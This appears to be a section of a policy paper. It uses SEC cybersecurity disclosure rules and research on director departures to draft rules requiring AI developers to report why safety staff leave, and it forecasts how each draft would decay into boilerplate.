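In July 2023 the SEC adopted two cybersecurity rules that make a useful comparison, because one covers single events and the other an annual description. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Once it decides that the incident is material, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. If it doesn't have all the required information by then, it must amend the report when it learns the rest. The company may delay the report only if the US Attorney General requests this in writing on grounds of national security or public safety.

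Morrison (2025), in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, summarises an analysis by the law firm Paul Hastings of 75 filings that 48 companies made up to October 2024. Companies made 32% of the filings within four days of discovering the incident and another 46% within five to eight days, even though the filing deadline is counted only from when the company decides that the incident is material. But fewer than 10% of the companies specified the material impact. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) likewise found that companies reported quickly and gave little more than the minimum detail.

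Some companies also reported too much. According to Debevoise (2025), a burst of early filings under Item 1.05 described incidents that the companies said had not materially affected their finances. The companies may have feared that the SEC would second-guess a decision not to report. The item was becoming less informative, like a standard warning that companies include whether or not it applies.

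The SEC's staff responded in May 2024 with *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to use a different item, such as Item 8.01 ("Other Events"), for incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. He wanted investors to be able to tell serious incidents from minor ones. A company that later decided an incident was material would still have to report it under Item 1.05.

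Companies took the advice. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post that draws on Debevoise's figures, reports that 28 companies used Item 8.01 after the statement, compared with 26 that used Item 1.05 in the whole period from December 2023 to February 2025. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 292,984 filings made between January 2022 and June 2026. The model labelled 309 as cybersecurity incidents, of which 48 were under Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, about two-thirds of the incidents appeared under other items, mostly Item 8.01. These counts are approximate, because a stronger model rated about 73% of the labels correct across all types of event.

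An SEC official had invited companies to use Item 8.01, so their move to it was not simply evasion, and it seems to have made Item 1.05 more informative. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported new incidents since April 2024, 15 of them under Item 1.05. Six of those 15 specified a material impact, which no company had done before April 2024.

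The drawback of Item 8.01 is that it has no required contents. Greenberg Traurig counted 26 companies that used it, and their reports were considerably shorter, generally giving only a high-level overview. A company that wants to say little can call an incident immaterial or say it is still deciding, and outsiders can seldom prove otherwise.

An exit filing should have a trigger that leaves the developer nothing to decide. If developers had to report only "significant" departures, or those "related to safety", they would decide which departures qualified before filing anything, and nobody outside would see that decision. The last day of employment is a better trigger because payroll records establish the date. The rule should also not let developers choose an alternative filing with looser content requirements.

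### Why the annual cybersecurity statement did worse

The SEC's other cybersecurity rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to describe in Item 1C of each annual report how they manage cybersecurity risks, how the board oversees them, and which managers are responsible. AT&T's filings show the difference between the two rules. In a Form 8-K of July 2024, which the Justice Department had allowed it to delay, the company wrote that it had learned on 19 April of a claim that someone had copied its call logs, and that the copying took place between 14 and 25 April. Its annual statement from February 2024 mentions the audit committee's oversight and a "large team of highly trained security professionals".

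Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured how much such annual statements varied. The average statement had 739 words, and the middle half ran from 516 to 925. The statements averaged about 50 specific items per 1,000 words. This was fairly low and in line with what Hope and colleagues had found for ordinary risk factors, even though the rule covered particular processes and responsibilities.

They also asked a language model to summarise each statement and calculated how much shorter the summary was. The average "bloat" was 0.59, equivalent to cutting 1,000 words to 410. This was lower than the 0.79 for the section of the annual report in which managers discuss their results. The cybersecurity statements were also mostly new content, rather than text moved from the companies' risk factors.

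The differences between companies are more worrying. Companies that had disclosed a past attack wrote no more specifically than others. A company's statement tended to match its closest competitors' in length and specificity, which suggests copying. Companies whose earlier reports contained more legal language, a rough sign of litigation risk, wrote shorter and less specific statements. Four industry experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed thought companies wrote the statements to comply rather than to inform, but saw some value in having to document who was responsible for what.

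Investors and analysts barely responded to the annual statements, but they do respond to incidents. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a review of 45 studies in which about three-quarters of reported breaches led to a significant fall in the share price. The weak response to the annual statements does not prove that they are empty, because investors may already have learned anything important from Form 8-K. Companies also have a legitimate reason to be vague, since describing their defences in detail could help an attacker. An AI developer could make the same argument about a few departures, such as a researcher resigning over a security hole that was still open, but not about most.

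An earlier rule change had already weakened companies' cybersecurity disclosures. Li and colleagues (2018) found that before the SEC issued guidance in 2011, few companies mentioned cyber risks, and those that did were more likely to suffer an attack later. After the guidance, they found, many more companies mentioned cyber risks, and the link between mentioning them and later being attacked became weaker. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which also cites this research, describes work by Chincholikar and Chawla, who examined SEC filings made after AI incidents and found that companies rarely mentioned the specific incident. A yearly statement on safety staffing would probably become boilerplate too, so the rule should require a statement about each departure.

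### Readers who use the answers

Deadlines and official questions help little if nobody needs the answers. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen American and international disclosure policies and asked when they changed behaviour. It describes a cycle in which people use the information in a decision they were going to make anyway, and the disclosing organisation notices that their choices have changed and improves to win them back. The cycle is most likely to work when the information reaches people at the time and place of the decision, in a form they can use quickly. It breaks if people ignore the information, or if the organisation cannot see that they have used it.

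Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest inspection in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. Customers could read the grade at the door and go elsewhere. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

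Later research undermined the evidence that the grades reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Illness then fell as the outbreak ended. The same method produced the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because inspectors can be generous near a grade boundary. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found serious grade inflation, with nearly every restaurant in San Diego receiving an A.

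Drinking water reports are a better measured success. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a rule that made larger American water suppliers mail every customer an annual report on contaminants. In Massachusetts, these suppliers cut their violations of drinking water rules by 30% to 44% as a result. Customers could not switch to another supplier, so the pressure must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from complaints, local politics or the managers' own embarrassment. This is encouraging for exit filings, because most people affected by an AI developer's decisions can't take their business elsewhere either.

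The filings would still need readers who regularly use them to make decisions. Safety researchers choosing an employer are one such group, and a developer competing for them would notice if they turned down its offers. The regulator would be another if it had to consider each developer's recent filings whenever it planned an inspection. An official choosing which developer to inspect would soon notice that twelve statements citing "personal reasons" don't help. If the filings only go into a public archive, years may pass before anyone complains that they are vague.

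### Fixed questions about checkable facts

A regulator could ask an open question, such as "Why did this person leave?", or a fixed one, such as "Did this person object in writing to the release of a model in the past year?" An open question allows for reasons the drafters did not foresee. But it also allows a vague answer such as "personal reasons", whereas a single email could contradict a "no" to the fixed question.

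Nobody appears to have tested the two kinds of question on the same filings. The nearest comparison is between Item 1.05, which lists required contents, and Item 8.01, which has no such list. Item 1.05 reports were longer and more detailed, but they also described more serious incidents, which would have given companies more to write about anyway. Earlier evidence points the same way. The date of an auditor's dismissal predicted restatements better than the company's account of disputes did, and investors in Japan can check a claim about audit fees against the published amounts.

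A missing fact can make a duty impossible to check. Companies must amend an Item 1.05 report within four business days of determining information that was missing from the original, but Greenberg Traurig found that they did not say when they learned it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of them met the deadline. A box for that date on the form would have let them check.

A fixed list of answers can change what people say even when they have nothing to hide. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. About 2% named one of four unusual problems when the question was open, but 60% did when the interviewer read out those four and invited people to name a different one if they preferred. A regulator that lists "pay", "relocation" and "family" as reasons for leaving should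 expect to get those answers more often than if it asked an open question.

Categories can also be too broad. Item 5.02 of Form 8-K covers both the departure of a chief executive and the appointment of a minor officer. Dolphin and colleagues found that the share price moved by more than twice its normal daily amount after 17% of chief executive departures but only 10% of minor officer appointments. An exit form with a single box for "disagreement" would not distinguish a dispute about office space from one about releasing a dangerous model.

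Filers will also learn the limits of each question. Companies can truthfully deny a "disagreement" with an auditor because the SEC defined the word so narrowly, and the supervisors in Campion's study seemed to avoid the boxes that required an explanation. With AI developers, the greater danger is that a question could change what happens before a departure. If the form asks about written objections, managers may encourage staff to raise concerns aloud instead of in writing. Critics of the SEC's cybersecurity rules, including the New York Stock Exchange, similarly warned that companies would design their policies around the disclosure form instead of their own needs.

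Business groups also object to the amount of detail. In April 2026 five trade associations, including the securities industry group SIFMA, asked the SEC to rescind both cybersecurity rules, or to narrow them and add a safe harbor for forecasts (Gharia 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that Item 106 gives too much weight to one type of risk and requires operational details, when companies should decide what is material. Letting companies decide may suit an annual report with hundreds of possible subjects, but in an exit filing it would have the same weakness as the materiality overlay that Atkins was considering.

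Combining fixed questions with an open one is safer than using either kind alone. The fixed questions should cover dates, roles, recorded objections and any payment in return for silence, because someone can check those answers against the company's records. The open question should go to the person who left, who is most likely to know of a reason for leaving that the drafters missed.

### How strong the evidence is

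| Feature | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from officials | Companies reuse wording that has already passed | Moderate. Companies became more specific after the SEC questioned their industry's leader, but staff tend to overlook text that looks normal. |
| An author from outside the company | A company with something to hide chooses the words | Weak. Auditors' new passages told investors little that they did not know, though companies revised the related notes. |
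| A deadline tied to an event | News arrives late, or inside text that hardly changes from year to year | Strong for speed, weak for detail. Companies could also avoid the required contents by deciding that an incident was immaterial. |
| Readers who use the answers regularly | Nobody notices that the answers are empty | Mixed. The best-known result, on restaurant grades and illness, did not hold up, but water suppliers committed fewer violations. |
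| Fixed questions about checkable facts | Vague answers that nobody can prove false | Moderate but indirect. Dates and fees have been more useful than explanations, but no direct comparison of the two kinds of question seems to exist. |

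## Drafting an AI exit filing and predicting how it would degrade

Under the simplest duty, the developer would answer one open question about why the person left. Under a more demanding duty, the developer would report verifiable facts, the leaver would answer the open question, and an official would compare the answers. Based on evidence from the United States and Japan, answers under the simplest duty would probably become boilerplate within about two years. The more demanding duty should keep more of its value, provided that leavers answer or officials examine the company's records.

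### Two draft rules

The open rule follows the general shape of Form 8-K:

> 1. When a member of a developer's safety staff leaves, the developer must file a statement with the regulator within four business days.
> 2. The statement must give the reasons for the departure, including any disagreement with the developer about safety.
> 3. The regulator will publish the statement.

The checked rule is longer:

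> 1. **Coverage.** The rule applies to anyone who, in any of their last 12 months, spent at least a quarter of their working time assessing or reducing the risks of the developer's models, whatever their job title or type of contract.
> 2. **Deadline.** Within ten business days after the person's last day, the developer must send a completed form to the regulator and a copy to the person.
> 3. **Questions for the developer.**
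>    - On what dates did the person join, give or receive notice, and leave? What roles did they hold in the last 12 months? How many safety staff does the developer have?
>    - Did the person raise any safety concern in the last 12 months, in writing or aloud? Give each concern's date, subject and recipient.
>    - What did the developer decide about each concern, and when? Did the person agree that the decision resolved it?
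>    - Did the developer offer anything of value in return for silence? Attach any agreement.
>    - When would the person's next shares have vested? Which models did the developer release, or plan to release, within 90 days of the departure?
> 4. **Questions for the person.** Why did you leave? Has the developer left out anything important? The person may answer the regulator directly, in confidence, within six months.
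> 5. **Review.** The regulator must check the developer's records if the person gives a safety reason for leaving or any concern remains unresolved. It must also check a random fifth of the other departures.
> 6. **Enforcement.** A senior executive must sign the form. The law penalises false answers and omissions. No contract or lawsuit may penalise the person for an honest answer.
> 7. **Publication.** The regulator will publish yearly totals.

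The coverage clause uses working time rather than job title because a developer can quickly change a title. Legislators may weaken such a clause before it takes effect. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the state's AI law narrowed the group of employees it protects.

The ban on restrictive contracts responds to a gap in the law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that OpenAI promised in 2024 not to enforce its exit terms, but the law did not change, and another developer could propose similar terms. Senator Grassley's bill would prevent people from signing away the rights it creates. It covers reports of lawbreaking, security vulnerabilities and dangers to the public, but a danger must be "substantial and specific". Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not cover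 fears about highly speculative future harms. It might therefore not protect a researcher who left for Jacob Coxon's reasons, which is why the checked rule protects any honest answer.

The leaver has six months to reply because the American rule for directors allows so little time. Under that rule, a company only has to show a director its account of the departure by the day it files, which can leave the director a few hours to read it and find a lawyer.

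Either rule needs a regulator. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, has proposed an industry-funded body supervised by a government agency, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It could pay market salaries and so hire people able to judge a technical dispute. But every member company would have a seat on its board, which creates a conflict of interest when the body has to decide whether those companies lied about their former staff.

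### How far the evidence on auditors and directors applies

AI safety staff seem readier to speak in public than auditors or directors. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left in a single week of February 2026. Jan Leike had done the same in 2024. These cases may not be representative, because people who leave quietly do not make the news.

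Public statements may also improve the filings less than expected. Eckstein and Granov found that when companies admitted a dispute with a director, the public often knew about it already. If AI developers behave the same way, their frankest filings will cover departures the regulator has already read about.

Enforcement is easier because there are few developers. Colleagues and rival employers notice when a researcher leaves, so a missing filing is hard to hide, and one official could read every filing. But a small group of companies can also quickly settle on common wording.

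Departing AI safety researchers have at least as much reason to keep quiet as departing directors do. In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues proposed that directors hide their reasons for leaving to protect their shares, business relationships and chances of another board seat. Safety researchers have similar motives, and the money at stake can be larger relative to their wealth. Directors of S&P 500 companies earned $321,220 on average in 2023, and many have another career, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

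Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for researchers than for directors. A director who dislikes the chief executive can usually say so without revealing a trade secret. A researcher's reason for leaving may be an unpublished test result from an unreleased model, which the researcher could disclose to a regulator in confidence but not in a frank public letter. Eckstein and Granov also want companies to remain able to sue directors for defamation if they resign in bad faith. Even a weak lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would frighten most employees, so the checked rule bars lawsuits over honest answers.

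The evidence on what companies write should apply well to AI developers, which have the same motives to be vague as other companies. The evidence on what leavers say is a weaker guide, because some researchers leave on principle and want people to know why. The share who speak will therefore probably be higher than among directors, but most will probably stay quiet.

### How the open rule would degrade

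The confidence levels below are judgements, since no data set is close enough to supply them.

For roughly the first six months, the filings would vary. A year after the rule on directors' departures took effect, *Director Resignations* still found letters ranging from the frank one at Corinthian Colleges to a LitFunding director's, which gave no reason. Some AI developers might likewise describe a real dispute at first because nobody had told them not to. Confidence in this prediction is only about 60%, because the developers' lawyers already know the wording that companies use for directors and could adopt it from the first day.

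Lawyers would write a template within a year (90% likely). The 2005 post advised companies that had no disagreement to say so and to give a reason. A law firm could send AI developers almost the same advice, and a developer with a real dispute could copy the wording. The template might read: "[Name] has left to pursue other opportunities. The departure did not result from any disagreement with the company about safety." It would probably be short. Eckstein and Granov found that companies often described a new director's background and expertise but gave a departing one only a sentence or two.

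By the end of the second year, at least three-quarters of the filings would give "other opportunities" or something equally empty as the reason, usually with a denial of any disagreement (85% confidence). The precedent is Japan, where 73% of companies gave "expiration of term" despite a duty to explain. Few filings would admit a disagreement, since American companies reported one in only 1.6% of departures in one study and 0.1% in another. Eckstein and Granov's figure of about 5%, derived from an older study, is too high because it divides 13 years of disputes by six years of resignations. At these rates, 40 departures would produce between zero and two admissions.

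This pattern is most likely to change if researchers publicly contradict the filings. If a developer denies any disagreement and the researcher describes one on X the next morning, the developer looks dishonest. After two or three such episodes, lawyers would probably advise developers to leave out the denial and keep "other opportunities", which is harder to disprove. The filings would then contain fewer false statements but no more information about why researchers leave.

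Some developers would also start to relabel departures (70%). Eckstein and Granov found that 293 of 500 companies used at least three of the terms "resign", "retire", "leave" and "not stand for re-election" for directors and executives who left early. Some of that variety must be accurate, since some people do retire. But in 2013 Walmart said that its chief executive, Michael Duke, was retiring, although shareholders had reportedly pressed for his removal after a bribery scandal in Mexico. An AI developer could describe a departure as the end of a fixed term, a sabbatical or a move to an advisory role, and then argue that nobody had left.

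Changing job titles would go further, because the departure of someone who isn't safety staff needs no filing at all. A developer could move a dissatisfied researcher to a "product quality" team three months before they left. Confidence that developers would do this is about 50%. The closest precedent is companies' switch to reporting cybersecurity incidents under a looser item of Form 8-K, but an SEC official had invited them to do that. Developers also have a reason to keep "safety" in job titles, since it helps them recruit.

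### Filings written by language models

Earlier filers copied one another's sentences, which software can detect. AI developers could instead have a language model reword the same empty answer for each filing.

Companies already use language models to write public statements. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the share of text that came from language models levelled off at around 15% on two large press release services, PRWeb and PRNewswire. Its method wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of text from before ChatGPT appeared. The paper suggests that generic machine-written language might suit companies that want to withhold sensitive information, but it did not test their motives.

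The most relevant study concerns risk factors. Giulia Redigolo of Esade, a Spanish business school, and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan examined more than five million sentences that American companies published between 2019 and 2024. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports that the number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's launch. Sections that relied more on AI were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Trading volumes were lower and prices reacted less in the minutes after these filings appeared. Investors may have found it harder to spot what was new, or stopped reading closely because they expected to learn little.

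*More Than Human* reaches the opposite conclusion about earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Between 2015 and 2024, AI-generated language was associated with larger share price responses and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, and further tests suggested that the language caused the improvement. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used it less. The results may differ because managers on an earnings call have new figures to explain, and clearer language can help people understand them. An exit filing is more like a risk factor, which depends on what the company is willing to admit, however well it is written.

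Redigolo and Marcarini's results suggest that companies using AI in the ordinary way get blander text, which a specificity score would detect. But most companies have no reason to aim for a good score. If a regulator published specificity scores, a developer could ask a model for a statement full of names and dates that still left out the reason for the departure, like the invented filing about Ines Moreau. This would take almost no effort. No study appears to have checked whether companies do this deliberately.

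Developers can use a model to defeat the boilerplate measure just as easily. "Having finished her current projects, she is taking on a fresh challenge elsewhere" shares no four-word phrase with "She has left to pursue other opportunities." If developers reword the stock answer each time, the filings will seem to become more original while the reasons stay the same. A regulator should therefore have people sort the filings by the reason given and use the text scores as a secondary check.

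Answers to live questions may be harder to automate. Irons (2025), in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, found that AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. This is a reason to prefer interviews to another round of letters, although managers can rehearse their answers with a model.

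The regulator should also be careful about having a model read the filings. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago says in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* that companies can write disclosures to draw favourable responses from language models. AI developers would be especially good at this. With only a few dozen short forms a year, officials can read them all themselves.

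### Which parts of the checked rule would last

The checked rule would degrade unevenly. The table gives predictions for its third year.

| Part of the rule | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, roles and team size | Accurate | 95% |
| Payments for silence | Mostly accurate, but some developers hide the payment in ordinary severance | 75% |
| Written concerns | Developers report most of them, but staff put fewer in writing | 65% |
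| Spoken concerns | Developers rarely report them | 80% |
| Whether a concern was resolved | Developers nearly always answer yes | 80% |
| The leaver's answers | About half of leavers reply, and most of those are frank | 55% |
| Review of company records | Works if officials have enough time and access | 50% |

The dates should stay accurate because payroll and share records would expose a false answer. They would also be useful on their own, since Fahlenbrach and colleagues linked directors' surprise departures to later lawsuits and restatements without using any stated reasons.

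The answers about concerns are more vulnerable because "resolved" is a matter of opinion and the developer would be judging its own response. A completed form might read, "Concern about testing time, raised 3 March. We discussed the schedule with the team on 10 March and consider the matter closed." Both dates could be right even if the researcher left because the discussion changed nothing. The form therefore also includes a question about whether the researcher agreed, and the researcher receives a copy.

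Managers could also weaken the form long before anyone leaves, by asking staff to raise problems in conversation rather than in writing. California's law requires large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously, so a developer may truthfully say it does not know whether a departing employee used that channel. In both cases, only the departing employee can supply the missing information.

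The least certain part of the forecast is whether leavers will reply. Confidentiality and the ban on restrictive contracts should help, but someone who still owns shares might not want to start an investigation. A reward could offset that reluctance. Since 2012 the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold, an average of about $5 million. Eckstein and Granov describe a similar proposal for directors, who could qualify for a reward by resigning with a letter that sets out their suspicions, the grounds for them and what they had done about the problem. Rewards would also tempt some people to exaggerate, so it would be sensible to try the rule without rewards first.

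How well the filings are reviewed would depend mainly on the regulator's budget and powers. An official who can read emails and interview colleagues can check whether a concern was resolved. If the official can only write to the developer, its lawyers will learn which answers stop further questions.

### A forecast for 40 departures

Suppose 40 safety staff leave their jobs, 12 of them over safety concerns. The figures below are illustrative and describe each rule about three years after it takes effect.

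Under the open rule, relabelling keeps four departures out of the filings. One filing discloses a dispute, probably one the researcher has already made public. Of the other 35 filings, 29 give the stock reason and six give a concrete, harmless one, such as a move to a university.

| What the regulator sees under the open rule | Left over safety | Left for other reasons | Chance of a safety reason |
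|---|---|---|---|
| Developer admits a safety dispute | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| "Other opportunities" | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Concrete harmless reason | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| No filing | 2 | 2 | Unknown to the regulator |

Before reading a filing, the regulator would put the chance that a departure had a safety reason at 30% (12 ÷ 40). After reading "other opportunities", it should put the chance at 31% (9 ÷ 29), so the most common filing is practically useless.

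The checked rule's wider definition of safety staff leaves only two departures unreported. Developers report an unresolved concern for seven of the 11 remaining people who left over safety. They also report one for eight of the 27 who left for other reasons, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Six of the 11 tell the regulator that they left over safety. That figure assumes a response rate close to the 60% in Campion's university survey, and that nearly everyone who replies is frank.

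| What the regulator sees under the checked rule | Left over safety | Left for other reasons | Chance of a safety reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver gives a safety reason | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Unresolved concern, but no safety reason from the leaver | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Neither | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| No filing | 1 | 1 | Unknown to the regulator |

The regulator would have to review the first 17 cases and about four of the other 21, for a total of about 21 reviews. If those reviews uncovered two more safety departures, the regulator would be aware of eight of the 12, compared with one under the open rule.

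This result depends heavily on the leavers' replies. If none of them replied, the regulator would have only the developers' forms. A form listing an unresolved concern would then have a 47% chance of covering a safety departure (7 ÷ 15), compared with 17% for a form without one (4 ÷ 23). That difference would still help officials decide where to look. But if developers also marked almost every concern as resolved, the checked rule would be nearly as uninformative as the open one. Suppose that unresolved concerns appeared for only one person who left over safety and one who did not. The other 36 forms would cover ten safety departures, a 28% chance. The checked rule therefore needs either candid leavers or officials who test what "resolved" means.

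### Whether a false formula is still useful

A supporter of the open rule could argue that even boilerplate has legal value. A developer that files "no disagreement about safety" has made a statement that emails may later contradict, which wouldn't be true if it had said nothing. On this view, the formula's purpose is to make concealment punishable, so it doesn't need to inform anyone when it is filed.

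The argument holds for the denial but not for the rest of the template. "To pursue other opportunities" is true of almost anyone who plans to work again, so it exposes the developer to little risk. Even the denial leaves room to dispute what counts as a disagreement. Hewlett-Packard's lawyers relied on such a dispute when Thomas Perkins resigned, and the SEC rejected their position but did not fine the company.

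A company would still be responsible for a false statement drafted with a language model. Chiu (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*, explains that misleading reports can lead to investor lawsuits and regulatory penalties. Britain's financial regulator penalised the supermarket chain Tesco in 2017 and Metro Bank in 2022 for defective disclosures to the market. But penalties deter only if they are large and likely enough.

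Suppose an honest account of a safety dispute would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 0.01%, or $100 million, and a false denial has a one in 20 chance of being discovered. A company that cared only about money would lie unless the penalty exceeded $2 billion ($100 million × 20). Few regulators impose fines that large for a false statement on a personnel form. A far smaller penalty could deter the executive who signs the form, because that person would bear all of it and receive little of the $100 million.

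Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would also help, by cutting the necessary fine to $200 million. The checked rule is meant to raise that chance by sending a copy of the form to the person most likely to know that it is false. Its questions are also narrower, so the developer has less room to argue about what its answer meant. The liability argument is therefore a better reason to adopt the checked rule than to accept boilerplate under the open one. Greater liability would probably make filings under the open rule even vaguer, since developers would avoid any statement that their own records might contradict.

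### What would prove the forecast wrong

The forecast includes some candour at the start, so a fair test of the open rule should use filings from the third year onwards. If the independent interviews in the monitoring procedure identify ten people who left over safety, and that reason appears in six or more of their filings, the forecast is wrong. If the predicted rate of one admission in 12 were correct and the departures were unrelated, that result would occur less than once in 10,000 trials.

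Other results would refute individual stages. The template prediction fails if readers who sort the first year's filings by reason find no common formula. The convergence prediction fails if fewer than half of the third year's filings give a stock reason. The regulator could test for relabelling by comparing the filings with payroll records and the roles leavers held a year earlier. If nearly every leaver who had done safety work appears in the filings, developers have not used job titles to avoid the rule.

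The predictions for the checked rule are too optimistic if fewer than one leaver in five replies, or if audits often find wrong dates and undisclosed payments. They are too pessimistic if leavers usually agree with the developer's claims that their concerns were resolved, or if staff still put concerns in writing as often as before the rule. The regulator can measure that last point only if it collects a year of figures on written concerns before the rule takes effect.
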